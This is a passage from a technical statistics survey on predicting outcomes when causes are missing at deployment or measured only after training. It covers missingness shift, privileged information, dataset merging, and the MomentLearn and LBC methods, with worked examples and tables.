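Mean imputation does less harm if the analyst also uses it in training. Catoire and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Le Morvan and colleagues showing that, for almost any filling rule, a sufficiently flexible model trained on filled-in data approaches the best possible predictor. Such a model can learn what usually happens to cases with a filled-in value, which a model trained only on complete records cannot.

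### When refitting is enough

An analyst who still has the training data can delete the X1 column and fit a new predictor. With enough data and a flexible enough function, least squares gives E[Y | x2], the same answer as averaging, without a separate model of X1. A linear function is not flexible enough in the example above, because the best straight line in x2 is flat and would predict 1 for everybody.

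Both methods rely on the training relationship between X1 and X2. If that relationship differs at deployment, the refitted predictor is wrong even though the mechanism of the outcome has not changed. Suppose that X1 equals b·X2 plus the same noise, where b was 1 in training. The right prediction is now b·x2², and the mean squared errors are as follows:

| b at deployment | Refitted predictor | Mean imputation | Average with the new b |
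|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 13 | 4 | 1 |

Averaging is easier to repair than refitting, because it keeps the model of the outcome separate from the model of the missing cause. The analyst needs some deployment cases where both X1 and X2 are measured, but doesn't need their outcomes. A city could install a temporary sensor for a few weeks, learn the new relationship between X1 and X2, and average the old predictor f over it.

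If we can't measure X1 at deployment, we may still be able to infer from its effects how it has changed. *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Domain Adaptation in Gaussian Causal Models* (2026) deals with a variable that is measured throughout training but never at deployment. It assumes that the causal graph is known and that only the missing variable's mechanism has changed. Suppose we still measure S, which equals X1 plus noise. The slope of S on X2 at deployment is then the new b. As with any proxy, this goes wrong if S has also changed for reasons unrelated to X1.

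### When a missing value is informative

Sensors usually break for reasons unrelated to the outcome, but people often leave questions blank for reasons related to it. Catoire and colleagues give the example of predicting severe brain injury from whether a patient takes anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots). A patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer, so a blank answer is evidence of an injury.

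Suppose 10% of patients have the injury, and the answer is blank for 60% of them and for 10% of everyone else. Then 15% of all patients have a blank answer, 6% with the injury and 9% without, so a patient with a blank answer has a 40% chance of having the injury. If the hospital removes the question, every answer is blank. A predictor that learned the 40% risk from blank answers will now assign it to every patient, although only 10% have the injury.

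Catoire and colleagues call a change in why values go missing a missingness shift. Such shifts create a trade-off between two ways of handling blanks. Fitting a separate predictor for each pattern of missing inputs uses the information in the blanks, whatever the reason for them, but ten inputs can have 1,024 patterns, and some will be too rare to learn from. Averaging over the missing values ignores this information, so a missingness shift does not affect a correctly estimated average. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026) also predicts that models that use the pattern of missing values will be less robust when the pattern changes.

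That average can be hard to estimate because it depends on values nobody recorded. The usual assumption is that, given the recorded data, whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. In simulations by Catoire and colleagues, separate predictors came close to the lowest possible error in all five scenarios, while averaging did so only in the two where that assumption held. But values went missing for the same reasons in training and testing, so the simulations did not include the kind of shift that averaging is meant to handle.

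### Missing values that look like zeros

Sometimes the records do not show which values are missing. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Official figures for the region put the true share between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly with no change in anyone's health.

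Zhou and colleagues model what they call underreporting completely at random, where each input j becomes zero with probability m_j, independently of everything else. These probabilities can differ between training and deployment, but the true inputs and the outcome have the same joint distribution in both. The analyst has outcomes only from training.

If the records do flag missing values, the problem reduces to covariate shift. Given the recorded inputs and the flags, the outcome has the same distribution in both environments, because the probability of a particular set of flags is the same for every outcome and so cancels out of the calculation. The result also holds if missingness depends on inputs that are always present, but not in the brain-injury example, where missingness depends on the outcome.

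A flexible predictor that uses the flags can therefore still be used if the training data contained enough cases with the same flags. If a cause was never missing in training, the analyst has to average over it or refit the predictor.

Without flags, keeping the old predictor can be worse than having none. Zhou and colleagues show this with the equations

X2 = a·X1 + noise
Y = b·X1 + c·X2 + noise

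where X1 and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. Both inputs are complete in training, but X1 always appears as zero at deployment. Take a = −10, b = 10 and c = 1. X1 raises the outcome directly and lowers it by the same amount through X2, so the outcome has a variance of only 2. The best training predictor is 10·x1 + x2, with an error of 1.

At deployment the first term is always zero, so nothing offsets the large swings in X2. The error rises to 101, whereas always predicting the mean gives an error of 2. With a = −b/c, the ratio of these two errors is (b² + 1)/(c² + 1), which can be arbitrarily large. Refitting on X2 alone gives x2/101, with an error of 1.99. Since X1 has mean zero, setting it to zero is mean imputation, so this example also shows that mean imputation can fail in a purely linear model.

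### Correcting for a change in recording

The analyst cannot usually work out how much is missing. If 25% of records show a vaccination, the true share could be 25% with nothing missing, or 50% with half of the vaccinations missing. But the true share is the same in training and deployment, so the recorded shares reveal how the recording rate has changed:

ρ = (share of nonzero values at deployment) / (share in training) = (1 − m_deployment) / (1 − m_training)

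For linear models, this is enough to find the best coefficients at deployment:

β = E[X̃ᵀX̃]⁻¹ · (ρ ⊙ E[X̃ᵀY])

X̃ stands for the recorded inputs, and ⊙ means that each input's entry is multiplied by its own ρ. The first average comes from deployment data, which need no outcomes, and the second comes from training data. (The published formula has 1 − ρ in place of ρ, but the steps of its derivation give ρ.)

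Suppose vaccinated patients spend 2 days in hospital on average and unvaccinated patients spend 10, and that 80% of patients are vaccinated. The training records mark only 40% of patients as vaccinated. The unmarked 60% include both vaccinated and unvaccinated patients, and their average stay is 4.67 days. A predictor fitted to these records therefore predicts 2 days for marked patients and 4.67 for unmarked ones.

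A new form then raises the marked share to 60%, so ρ is 1.5. In training, marked patients contributed 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 days to the overall average of 3.6. They now contribute 1.5 times as much, or 1.2 days. The other 2.4 days must come from the unmarked 40%, so their average stay is 2.4 / 0.4 = 6 days. The formula gives the same answer, and the analyst doesn't need to know that the true vaccination rate is 80%.

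Zhou and colleagues also propose a method that works with any type of model. For example, if the share of marked patients falls from 60% in training to 40% at deployment, the analyst randomly deletes a third of the marks in the training data and refits the predictor. This makes the training data match the deployment data, but it works only when more values are missing at deployment than in training.

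In tests on real inputs with artificial outcomes and missing values, the linear correction worked well. On bank data with more values missing at deployment than in training, it reduced a linear model's error from 37.1% to 33.9% of the outcome's variance, close to the 33.8% reached by a linear model trained on deployment outcomes. The deletion method was less reliable. It made boosted decision trees slightly worse on all three datasets when some inputs became more complete at deployment and others less complete.

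The correction failed when Zhou and colleagues used data from one hospital to predict deaths in intensive care at another. It raised the mean squared error from 0.143 to 0.439 in one direction and from 0.122 to 0.373 in the other, while always predicting the average gave about 0.09. They point out that the hospitals probably differed in much more than their record-keeping. The method is better suited to a sudden change of form or policy at a single hospital, but they had no data from such a case.

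Later methods try to prepare for missingness shifts without seeing any deployment data. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) introduces StableMiss. In simulations where values were missing at random in training but missingness depended on recorded values in testing, StableMiss came 39% closer to the lowest possible error than the next best method. When the training and testing conditions were swapped, it came 24% closer. *MIRRAMS* (2025) deletes extra values during training so that the predictor learns to cope with many patterns of missing values, but warns that a badly chosen deletion rate can harm performance.

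Other work looks at earlier steps in the analysis. A model that fills in missing values can learn only from cases where the value is present, and these may differ from the cases where it is missing. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) treats this as a distribution shift and corrects for it by giving more weight to complete cases that resemble the incomplete ones. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) studies the effect of choosing between classifiers using validation data whose pattern of missing values differs from the pattern at deployment.

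### Whole blocks of missing inputs

Hospitals often differ in which types of data they have, rather than in single inputs. One may have scans but no genetic data, while another has only structured records and doctors' notes. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026) combine such sources in *Multimodal domain adaptation under label shift and blockwise missing modalities* to predict the unknown outcomes of a new group of patients.

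They assume label shift, so patients with the same outcome have the same distribution of inputs everywhere. Every outcome that occurs at deployment must also occur in each training source. One block of inputs, the reference block, has to be available everywhere. In the main version of the method, the deployment data contain every block and only the training sources have gaps. The method has five steps:

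1. Summarise each block with a few scores.
2. Estimate how common each outcome is at deployment, by finding the mixture of outcomes that best explains the reference scores there.
3. Weight the training cases so that their outcomes have the same mixture.
4. Find combinations of reference scores that are strongly correlated with the other blocks at deployment. In each training source, learn to predict these combinations from whichever other blocks it has, which puts the blocks on a common scale.
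5. Learn how much more likely the resulting scores are under one outcome than another, and combine this with the estimated frequency of each outcome.

The weighting has to come before the fourth step because correlations between blocks depend on how common the outcome is. Suppose two measurements are each 1 unit higher in sick patients and otherwise unrelated. Their covariance is p·(1 − p), where p is the share of patients who are sick. It is 0.09 if 10% are sick and 0.25 if half are, even though the disease has the same effect on each measurement in both cases.

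How often cancer returns also matters in the last step. For example, a set of scores might be three times as likely in patients whose cancer returns as in those whose cancer does not. A patient with these scores has a 40% risk of recurrence if cancer returns in 18.2% of patients, and a 52% risk if it returns in 26.4%.

These recurrence rates are from the main test, which predicted whether kidney cancer would return within a year of surgery. Wang and colleagues trained on 5,674 patients from 2000 to 2016, each missing at least one of the five blocks of inputs, and tested on 379 patients from 2017 to 2022 who had all five. The Brier skill score in the table is the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting the average risk. The calibration gap is the difference between the average predicted risk and the actual recurrence rate.

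| Method | Brier skill score | Calibration gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.419 | 0.2 points | 0.903 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.346 | 8.5 points | 0.901 |
| LASSO (sparse linear model) | 0.302 | 7.5 points | 0.875 |

The AUC measures how well a method ranks patients by risk. The new method and XGBoost ranked them about equally well, so most of the improvement over XGBoost came from estimating the level of risk more accurately. XGBoost and LASSO had no correction for the change in recurrence rate, so the comparison is a weak test of the new way of combining blocks. When Wang and colleagues ran their method without the alignment in step 4, its score fell to 0.348. Only 18 of the 379 test patients had outcomes checked by a doctor. The rest had labels from an algorithm that reads medical records.

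Label shift is also a doubtful assumption here, because inputs such as tumour stage are more likely to cause recurrence than to result from it. If recurrence became more common only because more patients had advanced tumours, the risk for a patient with a given tumour should not change.

A supplementary analysis comes closer to the case of a cause that goes missing at deployment. It covers later patients with only two or three of the five blocks, and uses only the algorithm's labels. Both standard methods predicted risk more accurately than the new method. With two blocks, the Brier skill scores were 0.234 for the new method, 0.340 for XGBoost and 0.382 for LASSO. With three, they were 0.301, 0.391 and 0.324 respectively.

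### Variables available only in training

Sometimes an analyst knows from the start that a variable will be available only in training. A model that predicts a patient's health a year ahead can learn from test results at six months, but a doctor using the model does not have those results yet. In 2009, Vapnik and Vashist called such variables privileged information and proposed that models could learn faster by using them in training.

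Privileged information is claimed to reduce the number of cases a model needs to approach the best achievable error. It cannot lower that error, because a predictor refitted without it reaches the same error with enough data. In theory, under favourable conditions, privileged information makes the extra error from having only n cases shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Ignoring constants, reducing this extra error to 0.01 would take 100 cases instead of 10,000.

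One popular method, distillation, first trains a "teacher" model on all the variables, then trains a "student" to reproduce the teacher's predictions from only the inputs available at deployment. The teacher's predictions are less noisy than the outcomes, but this does not help if both models are linear regressions fitted by least squares to the same cases. The student then has exactly the same coefficients as a regression that never used the missing variable, because the teacher's residuals are uncorrelated with the student's inputs and removing them does not change the student's fit. Any benefit must then come from something else, such as extra cases without outcomes or knowledge of the causal structure.

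Causal structure can help a lot. Suppose that an input X affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable M:

M = X + noise of variance 1
Y = M + noise of variance 9

where X has variance 1. Regressing Y on X directly estimates the total effect with a variance of about 10/n. Estimating the effect of X on M and the effect of M on Y separately, then multiplying them, gives a variance of about 5.5/n. The analyst therefore needs only about 55 cases to match the precision of a direct regression on 100. Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021) proved that a method of this type learns more efficiently in linear systems where the privileged information consists of measurements taken between the prediction and the outcome. It also generally did better than ordinary training on three real datasets, especially when data were scarce.

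The saving depends on the assumed structure being correct. If X also has a direct effect of size c on the outcome, the true total effect is 1 + c, but the two-step estimate approaches 1 + c/2 as the amount of data grows.

The evidence for privileged information in general is weaker. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin and colleagues (2024) argue that existing theory gives little reason to expect a benefit. They attribute many reported improvements to quirks of the datasets or changes in model design. In their experiments across several fields, leading methods failed to transfer useful knowledge from the privileged variables. Even a successful student model relies on the relationship between the privileged variable and the other inputs in the training data. If that relationship changes, the student fails in the same way as a refitted predictor.

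## Can a predictor use a cause that was not measured in training?

Privileged information is available in training but not at deployment. The reverse also happens, for example when a hospital adds a genetic test after training its predictor. The test results may be very informative, but no past case shows how they relate to the outcome.

The two laboratories described earlier have this problem. Laboratory A has records of X1, X2 and the outcome, while Laboratory B has X2 and X3 but no outcomes. In the three-cause example, Laboratory B can take Laboratory A's model and average over X1. This gives the marginal predictor 2·x2 + 7, which has a mean squared error of 11. Of this, 9 comes from ignoring X3, 1 from the missing X1 and 1 from the noise. If Laboratory B knew how X3 affects the outcome, it could use 2·x2 + 3·x3 + 1, which would reduce the error to 2. Guo and colleagues ask how much of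 this reduction Laboratory B can achieve without seeing any outcomes.

### Why agreement on the shared input is not enough

The two laboratories' predictors ought to agree about X2, the input they share. If we average Laboratory B's predictor over X3, we should get 2·x2 + 7, the same as when we average Laboratory A's over X1. But for any number c, the predictor

2·x2 + 7 + c·(x3 − 2)

meets this requirement, because x3 − 2 averages zero at every value of x2. Its error is 2 + (3 − c)², which is 2 if c is 3, 11 if c is 0, and 38 if c is −3. A guess in the wrong direction is therefore much worse than ignoring X3. Guo and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem along these lines: in general, agreement on the shared inputs does not determine the right predictor for the deployment environment.

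Even the full distribution of Laboratory A's data, rather than just the averages, may not reveal the effect of X3. If X3 and the noise are normally distributed, Laboratory A's residuals are normal with variance 10. Any coefficient c on X3 between −3.16 and 3.16 produces the same distribution if the noise has variance 10 − c². No algorithm can therefore distinguish the true coefficient of 3 from −3 or 0, however much data both laboratories collect.

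The marginal predictor is the cautious choice here. If Laboratory B gives X3 a weight of b and the true coefficient is c, the error is 11 + b² − 2·b·c. The error is 11 for every c when b = 0, but any other weight gives an error above 11 for some coefficients that fit the data, including c = 0.

### Merging datasets with different variables

*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) describes the marginal problem as finding a joint distribution from separate datasets whose variables overlap. How hard this is depends on which variables appear together.

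The problem is easiest when, for every variable, some dataset contains that variable and all its causes. Each mechanism can then be estimated from one dataset, and the mechanisms can be chained together to predict an outcome from a cause that was never measured in the same people. Suppose one study finds lung damage in 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. Another, which did not record smoking, finds a disease in 50% of people with lung damage and 5% of people without it. If smoking affects the disease only through lung damage, and nothing else influences both, a smoker's risk is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%, and a non-smoker's is 9.5%.

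Someone could later check that prediction by measuring both. *Merging joint distributions via causal model classes with low VC dimension* (2018) proposes judging causal models this way, by whether they correctly predict joint distributions that nobody has yet observed, rather than by whether they are "the true" model.

Prediction is harder when each cause was recorded with the outcome, but in separate datasets. Suppose that in a trial, 70% of treated patients recover and 50% of untreated patients do. A second study of the same population, in which half the patients were treated, recorded who carried a gene but not who was treated. In that study, 80% of carriers recovered and 40% of non-carriers did. If half the patients carry the gene, and carriers are as likely to be treated as non-carriers, both studies are consistent with any recovery rate from 60% to 100% among treated carriers.

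One way to choose is the maximum entropy principle, which selects the joint distribution that adds the least structure beyond what the data require. In this example it gives 88%. Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum and Janzing (2021), in *Obtaining Causal Information by Merging Datasets with MAXENT*, use it to ask whether where people live affects depression directly or only through age and sex. They imagine three studies of depression, by region, by age and by sex, and a fourth of age and sex across regions. They prove that, for yes-or-no variables, a predictor built from the merged datasets gives a higher likelihood to cases with complete records than a predictor built from any one of them. The theorem applies only if each input was measured together with the outcome in at least one dataset.

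The direction of causation can also affect the merged predictor. In *Causal vs. Anticausal merging of predictors*, Garrido Mejia, Blöbaum and colleagues study a yes-or-no outcome with two continuous inputs. If every pair of variables appears together somewhere in the data, a causal version of maximum entropy gives logistic regression when the inputs cause the outcome, and linear discriminant analysis when the outcome causes them.

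Another option is to assume that the effects of the causes add up. The treatment then raises recovery by 20 points with or without the gene, and the answer for treated carriers is 90%. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) proves that, for a class of nonlinear additive mechanisms, experiments that change one cause at a time, together with ordinary observations, are enough to determine what happens when several change at once. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2026) extends the maximum entropy method to experiments of this kind. On synthetic data, the extended method identified causes about as well as a standard test that requires joint observations of all the variables.

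The causal marginal problem is to find every joint causal model that is consistent with the separate ones. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) applies it to questions about individuals, such as whether a treated patient who recovered would also have recovered without treatment. From the trial alone, the chance that they would have is between 29% and 71%. Suppose the second study had found that all carriers recover, but only 20% of non-carriers do. Carriers make up half the population and recover with or without treatment, so at least 50% of all patients would recover untreated. The trial shows that no more than 50% do, so no non-carrier recovers without treatment, and the chance must be 71%. Merging the models usually narrows the range without reducing it to a single number.

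These methods do not solve Laboratory B's problem, because no dataset contains both X3 and the outcome. Given only the two laboratories' data, maximum entropy makes X3 independent of the outcome among cases with the same X2. Laboratory B would then return to the marginal predictor, which has an error of 11.

### Assuming a link between two separate files

Statisticians have long studied this pattern of data as statistical matching. For example, a lender may know which customers repaid their loans and a supermarket may know what its customers buy, but privacy rules prevent them from linking the records. Classical methods often assume that the outcome and the new variable are independent given the shared inputs. This assumption makes it possible to merge the data but makes the new variable useless for prediction, as Koo, Lim and Sohn (2026) point out in *Statistical Matching via Schrödinger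 Bridge beyond Conditional Independence*.

Their alternative starts from that independent distribution and changes it as follows:

1. Choose a cost for each pair of values of the outcome and the new variable, with a low cost for pairs that seem to belong together.
2. Make low-cost pairs more common and high-cost pairs rarer, while keeping the distribution within each file as observed. A setting λ controls how far to go, with small values producing strong dependence.
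3. Use the resulting joint distribution to fill in the missing variable in each file, and train a predictor on the completed data.

One of their cost functions treats a value of the outcome and a value of the new variable as compatible if both occur with similar values of the shared inputs. For example, if people who repay their loans and people who buy fresh vegetables both tend to be older, the method will link repayment with vegetables. For normally distributed variables, they prove that some value of λ recovers the true joint distribution exactly if the link between the outcome and the new variable among people of the same age has the same sign as the link through age.

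Koo and colleagues tested this with normally distributed variables. The outcome and the new variable each had a correlation of 0.5 with the shared input. They chose λ using 50 complete records. The table gives the share of the outcome's variance that each predictor explained.

| Correlation of outcome and new variable | Shared input only | Merged files | Complete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.260 | 0.209 | 0.262 |
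| 0.7 | 0.256 | 0.441 | 0.485 |
| 0.9 | 0.255 | 0.723 | 0.730 |

The merged files recover most of the missing information when the correlation is strong, but make predictions worse when it is weak. At a correlation of 0.5, the method scored 0.238, while the shared input alone could in theory explain 0.25 of the variance. Koo and colleagues say little useful dependence remains at that level, but for these normal variables a predictor with complete records could in theory explain 0.33.

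By a rough calculation, a linear regression fitted to the 50 complete records alone would explain about as much as the merged files do at a correlation of 0.7. Laboratory B has no such records. The cost function based on shared inputs wouldn't help it either, because X2 and X3 are independent in the example. Every value of X3 occurs with the same average X2, so all values of X3 look equally compatible with any outcome.

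*Cross-Block Conditioning in Deep Boltzmann Machines for Statistical Data Fusion* (2026) uses a neural network to link the files. It acknowledges that the merged data do not identify the joint distribution of variables kept in separate files, and that an analyst cannot test the linking assumption on those data. Checking the results was possible only because the test cases happened to contain both sets of variables.

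An analyst can also report every answer that the data allow instead of choosing one. *Partially Linear Models under Data Combination* (2022) derives the set of regression coefficients consistent with the data when the outcome and the inputs come from samples that cannot be merged. In the example with a normal X3, that set runs from −3.16 to 3.16. *Semiparametric Inference for Partially Identifiable Data Fusion Estimands via Double Machine Learning* (2025) addresses the added uncertainty from estimating such ranges with a limited sample.

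### What the residuals reveal

Guo and colleagues' way out is to look for traces of X3 in Laboratory A's errors. As before, the residual is

R = 3·D + ε

where D is X3 minus its mean and ε is the noise. Laboratory B can measure the variance of X3, but since nobody knows the variance of the noise, it can't work out how much of the residuals' variance of 10 comes from X3.

The third moment, which is the average of the cube, avoids this difficulty. Expanding the cube gives

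E[R³] = 27·E[D³] + 27·E[D²·ε] + 9·E[D·ε²] + E[ε³]

The two middle terms are zero because D and ε are independent and each has mean zero. If the noise is symmetric, positive and negative values of ε³ cancel, so the last term is also zero and only 27·E[D³] remains.

Let X3 be 1 plus a standard exponential variable. It has mean 2 and variance 1, as in the original example, but it is skewed, with most values below 2 and a few far above it. Its third central moment, E[D³], is 2, which Laboratory B can estimate from its own data. The third moment of Laboratory A's residuals is 27 × 2 = 54. Dividing 54 by 2 and taking the cube root gives 3, the coefficient that neither laboratory could have estimated alone. The method also recovers the sign, because a coefficient of −3 would make the third moment −54.

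If X3 is symmetric, both third moments are zero and the calculation becomes 0/0. The fourth moment still gives the size of the coefficient if X3 is uniformly distributed and the noise is normal. No moment gives the sign, because reversing the effect of a symmetric variable leaves the distribution of the residuals unchanged. Other research could supply the sign, for example by showing that the gene raises the risk. If X3 is normal, finding even the size requires knowing the variance of the noise.

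The assumption about the noise matters even when X3 is skewed. If we assume only that the noise averages zero at every value of X3, without requiring it to be symmetric or independent of X3, coefficients from 0 to 3 fit the data. A negative coefficient would turn the long tail of X3 into a long negative tail in Laboratory A's residuals, which they don't have. We need the stronger assumption about the noise to narrow the range to 3.

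### MomentLearn

Guo and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called MomentLearn. It also allows the effect of X3 to depend on the other causes, so it estimates a separate slope for each combination of x1 and x2. The steps are as follows:

1. In the training data, fit a predictor f(x1, x2) of the outcome.
2. Compute the residuals and cube them.
3. From the unlabelled deployment data, estimate the mean μ and the third central moment k of X3.
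4. Fit a second model h(x1, x2) so that k·h³ matches the average cubed residual among cases with the same x1 and x2. This h is the estimated slope of the outcome with respect to X3.
5. For a deployment case with values x2 and x3, compute f(x1, x2) + h(x1, x2)·(x3 − μ) for many values of x1 from the training data, and average the results.

To see why the fourth step needs a model and not just a number, let the outcome be

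Y = X1 + 2·X2 + (2 + X1)·X3 + noise

so that X3 has a stronger effect when X1 is high. The average cubed residual is then 2·(2 + x1)³, which is 16 when x1 is 0 and 128 when x1 is 2. Dividing by k = 2 and taking cube roots gives slopes of 2 and 4, as it should. X1 averages 1, so the average slope is 3, and the final predictor is 2·x2 + 3·x3 + 1, the best available. Cubing makes the order of the steps important. If X1 is normally distributed and the analyst averages the cubed residuals over all patients before taking the cube root, the result is 3.3 instead of 3.

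The derivation treats the outcome as linear in X3, with a slope equal to the derivative of the true equation at the mean of X3. This is exact in both examples because neither contains a higher power of X3. For other equations, it is an approximation that works best when X3 stays close to its mean.

### How well it works

In synthetic tests, where the true equation was known, MomentLearn generally performed well but was weak when the equation contained squared terms. The table shows how squares can affect the error with the exponential X3. It replaces 3·X3 in the original equation with other functions and gives the mean squared errors with unlimited data.

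| Contribution of X3 | Marginal predictor | MomentLearn | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3·X3 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| X3² | 42 | 12.3 | 2 |
| (X3 − 2)² | 10 | 14.6 | 2 |

With X3², the slope at the mean is 4 and the best straight line has a slope of 6, but the cubed residuals are also affected by the curvature and give an estimate of 8.5. MomentLearn still removes most of the avoidable error because the outcome rises with X3. In the last row, outcomes are higher for patients with unusually low or high values of X3. The true slope at the mean is zero, but MomentLearn estimates 4.9, and Laboratory B would predict better by ignoring X3.

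Guo and colleagues also compared the method with training directly on labelled deployment cases. MomentLearn, which uses no deployment labels, did better when there were fewer than about 100 labelled cases. This threshold will vary with the amount of training data. In the linear example, with 1,000 training cases and plenty of unlabelled deployment data, MomentLearn's error is on average about 0.08 above the minimum of 2. An ordinary regression on X2 and X3 gets equally close with about 80 labelled deployment cases. If MomentLearn had 10,000 training cases, the regression would need about 800 to match it.

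Third moments are hard to estimate because cubing gives a few extreme cases a very large influence. In the linear example, the estimated coefficient has a standard error of about 7.5/√n, or 0.24 with 1,000 training cases. About 28 training cases give the same precision as one labelled deployment case. But hospitals often have thousands of old records and no outcomes for a new test, so using the old records this way may still be worthwhile.

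Weak causes are a bigger problem. Even if X3 has no effect, random variation among 1,000 training cases typically produces a third moment of about 0.08, positive or negative. Halving this and taking the cube root gives a coefficient of about 0.3. Because of the cube root, reducing that error tenfold would take a million times as many cases. In some of their tests, Guo and colleagues kept the coefficient of the missing cause large, which avoids this difficulty, but researchers with a newly measured variable don't know whether its effect is large.

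The evidence for MomentLearn comes from simulated data, apart from a test on mtcars, a dataset of 32 cars. With 32 cases, the standard error in the linear example would be about 1.3, so a dataset of that size provides little evidence of how the method would perform in a hospital.

### When the assumptions fail

MomentLearn assumes that the causes are independent, that the noise is symmetric and added to the outcome, that only one cause is hidden in training, and that X3 has the same distribution in training and deployment. The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time in the linear example, again with unlimited data.

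| Change | Estimated coefficient | MomentLearn | Marginal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Noise is exponential | 3.04 | 2 | 11 |
| Another hidden cause, with coefficient 3 | 3.8 | 11.6 | 20 |
| Another hidden cause, with coefficient −4 | −3.3 | 58.1 | 27 |
| X3 varies twice as much at deployment | 1.5 | 11 | 38 |
| Mean of X3 is 4 at deployment | 3 | 38 | 47 |
| X2 and X3 have a correlation of 0.6 | 3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |

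Skewed noise hardly matters in the second row, because its third moment is only 2 and that of X3's contribution is 54. It matters much more when the cause is weak. If X3 has no effect but the noise is exponential, all the skewness is attributed to X3 and the estimated coefficient is 1. Noise whose variance differs between patients does not distort the estimate if the noise is symmetric and its variance is unrelated to X3. If the variance is larger for patients with high values of X3, the term 9·E[D·ε²] is no longer zero and the estimated coefficient is too high.

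A second hidden cause is the most dangerous change in the table. Here X4 has the same distribution as X3, but neither laboratory measures it. X3 contributes 54 to the residuals' third moment and X4 contributes −4³ × 2 = −128, so the total is −74. MomentLearn therefore estimates a coefficient of about −3.3 for X3, which wrongly implies that X3 lowers the outcome. With enough data, higher moments could expose the mistake, because a similar calculation based on fifth powers gives about −3.8. But MomentLearn doesn't make this check, and fifth powers are even more sensitive to extreme cases than cubes. The assumption of a single hidden cause is seldom realistic in medicine. Many small independent causes distort the estimate less than one large one, because the third moment depends on the cube of each coefficient. A hundred causes like X4 with coefficients of 0.3 would add as much variance as X3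 does, but only a tenth as much to the third moment.

If Laboratory B measures several new causes at once, the third moment gives only one equation for several unknown coefficients. Higher moments provide more equations but are even harder to estimate. In *LBC*, Noh, Seong and colleagues (2024) criticise MomentLearn for becoming less stable as the share of new variables grows and for being limited to simple linear or polynomial models.

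MomentLearn has to take the mean and third moment of X3 from the deployment data because X3 was never measured in training. In the rows where X3 changes, a higher mean at deployment makes its predictions too low by 6 on average, the same error as the marginal predictor's. Laboratory B still gains something from MomentLearn here, but X3 is more useful for distinguishing between patients than for estimating the overall level of risk.

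The options for handling dependence between causes differ by pair. When X2 and X3 are correlated, the training predictor already includes part of X3's effect in its estimate of X2's effect, and MomentLearn then counts that part again. Laboratory B has measured both, so it could correct this by replacing the overall mean of X3 with the average for patients with the same x2, and using the third moment of X3's deviation from that average. But nobody has measured X1 and X3 together, so the laboratories can't check whether lifestyle and genes are related.

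A few labelled patients could show whether to trust the result, because choosing between two finished predictors takes far fewer outcomes than training a new one. In the linear example, MomentLearn's error is 9 lower than the marginal predictor's if the assumptions hold, and 31 higher with the harmful X4.

### What a variable's name reveals

A newly measured variable usually has a name, and people often know something about what it means. A doctor who learns that a patient has a family history of heart disease will raise the estimated risk, even if the hospital's old records didn't include family history. Noh and colleagues use a language model to supply this kind of knowledge. Their method, LBC, turns each row of a table into a sentence that lists the variables and their values, then trains the model to predict the outcome from that sentence. At deployment, LBC adds the new variables to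 the front of the sentence. It also replaces numbers with categories such as "high" and "low", because the model can apply what it learned from text more easily to words than to numbers.

The LBC experiments created new variables by deleting a random half of the columns in existing datasets and restoring them only for testing. On eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, LBC averaged 81.7% accuracy with the language model GPT-J and 81.0% with Llama 3. Five standard methods could use only the columns that had not been deleted, and the best of them averaged 77.5%.

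The GPT-J version's advantage over the best standard method on each dataset varied. It was 10.7 points on loans and 6.3 on credit cards, but no more than 2.4 on any other dataset, and on salaries the GPT-J version scored a point lower. This could be because the deleted columns mattered more for loans and credit cards. But the datasets are public and popular, and they, or discussions of them, may have been included in the language models' original training data, so a private hospital database would be a more convincing test.

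The comparison also can't separate the effect of the extra columns from the effect of the model, because LBC changes both. Noh and colleagues do report that the new variables raised the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Unlike MomentLearn, LBC can work with a symmetric variable or with several new causes at once, because its information about them comes from outside the data. That information doesn't help when a column has an uninformative name, such as "marker 17", or when the relationship in a particular hospital differs from what people have generally written about it.

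## What carries over when a cause stops acting or a new one starts?

The genome in the two-laboratory example was affecting patients before anybody measured it, so the old records contain traces of its effect. They contain no traces of a cause that starts acting only after training. If a cause stops acting, the old records describe an effect that no longer exists, as happened when missed student-loan payments stopped lowering credit scores. In both cases the equation for the outcome changes, but the invariance principle assumes it stays the same. How much of the old predictor an analyst can keep depends on what has changed and on how the causes combine.

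### What a new intercept can repair

In the three-cause example, the predictor fitted without X3 is x1 + 2·x2 + 6, and its mean squared error is 10. At deployment, X3 may drop to zero for everyone, X2 may keep varying but stop affecting the outcome, or a new independent cause X4, with mean 1 and variance 1, may start adding 2·X4 to the outcome. The last three columns of the table are mean squared errors.

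| Change | Predictions on average | Old predictor | With a new intercept | Best possible from x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | correct | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| X3 drops to zero | 6 too high | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 stops acting | 2 too high | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| X4 starts acting | 2 too low | 18 | 14 | 14 |

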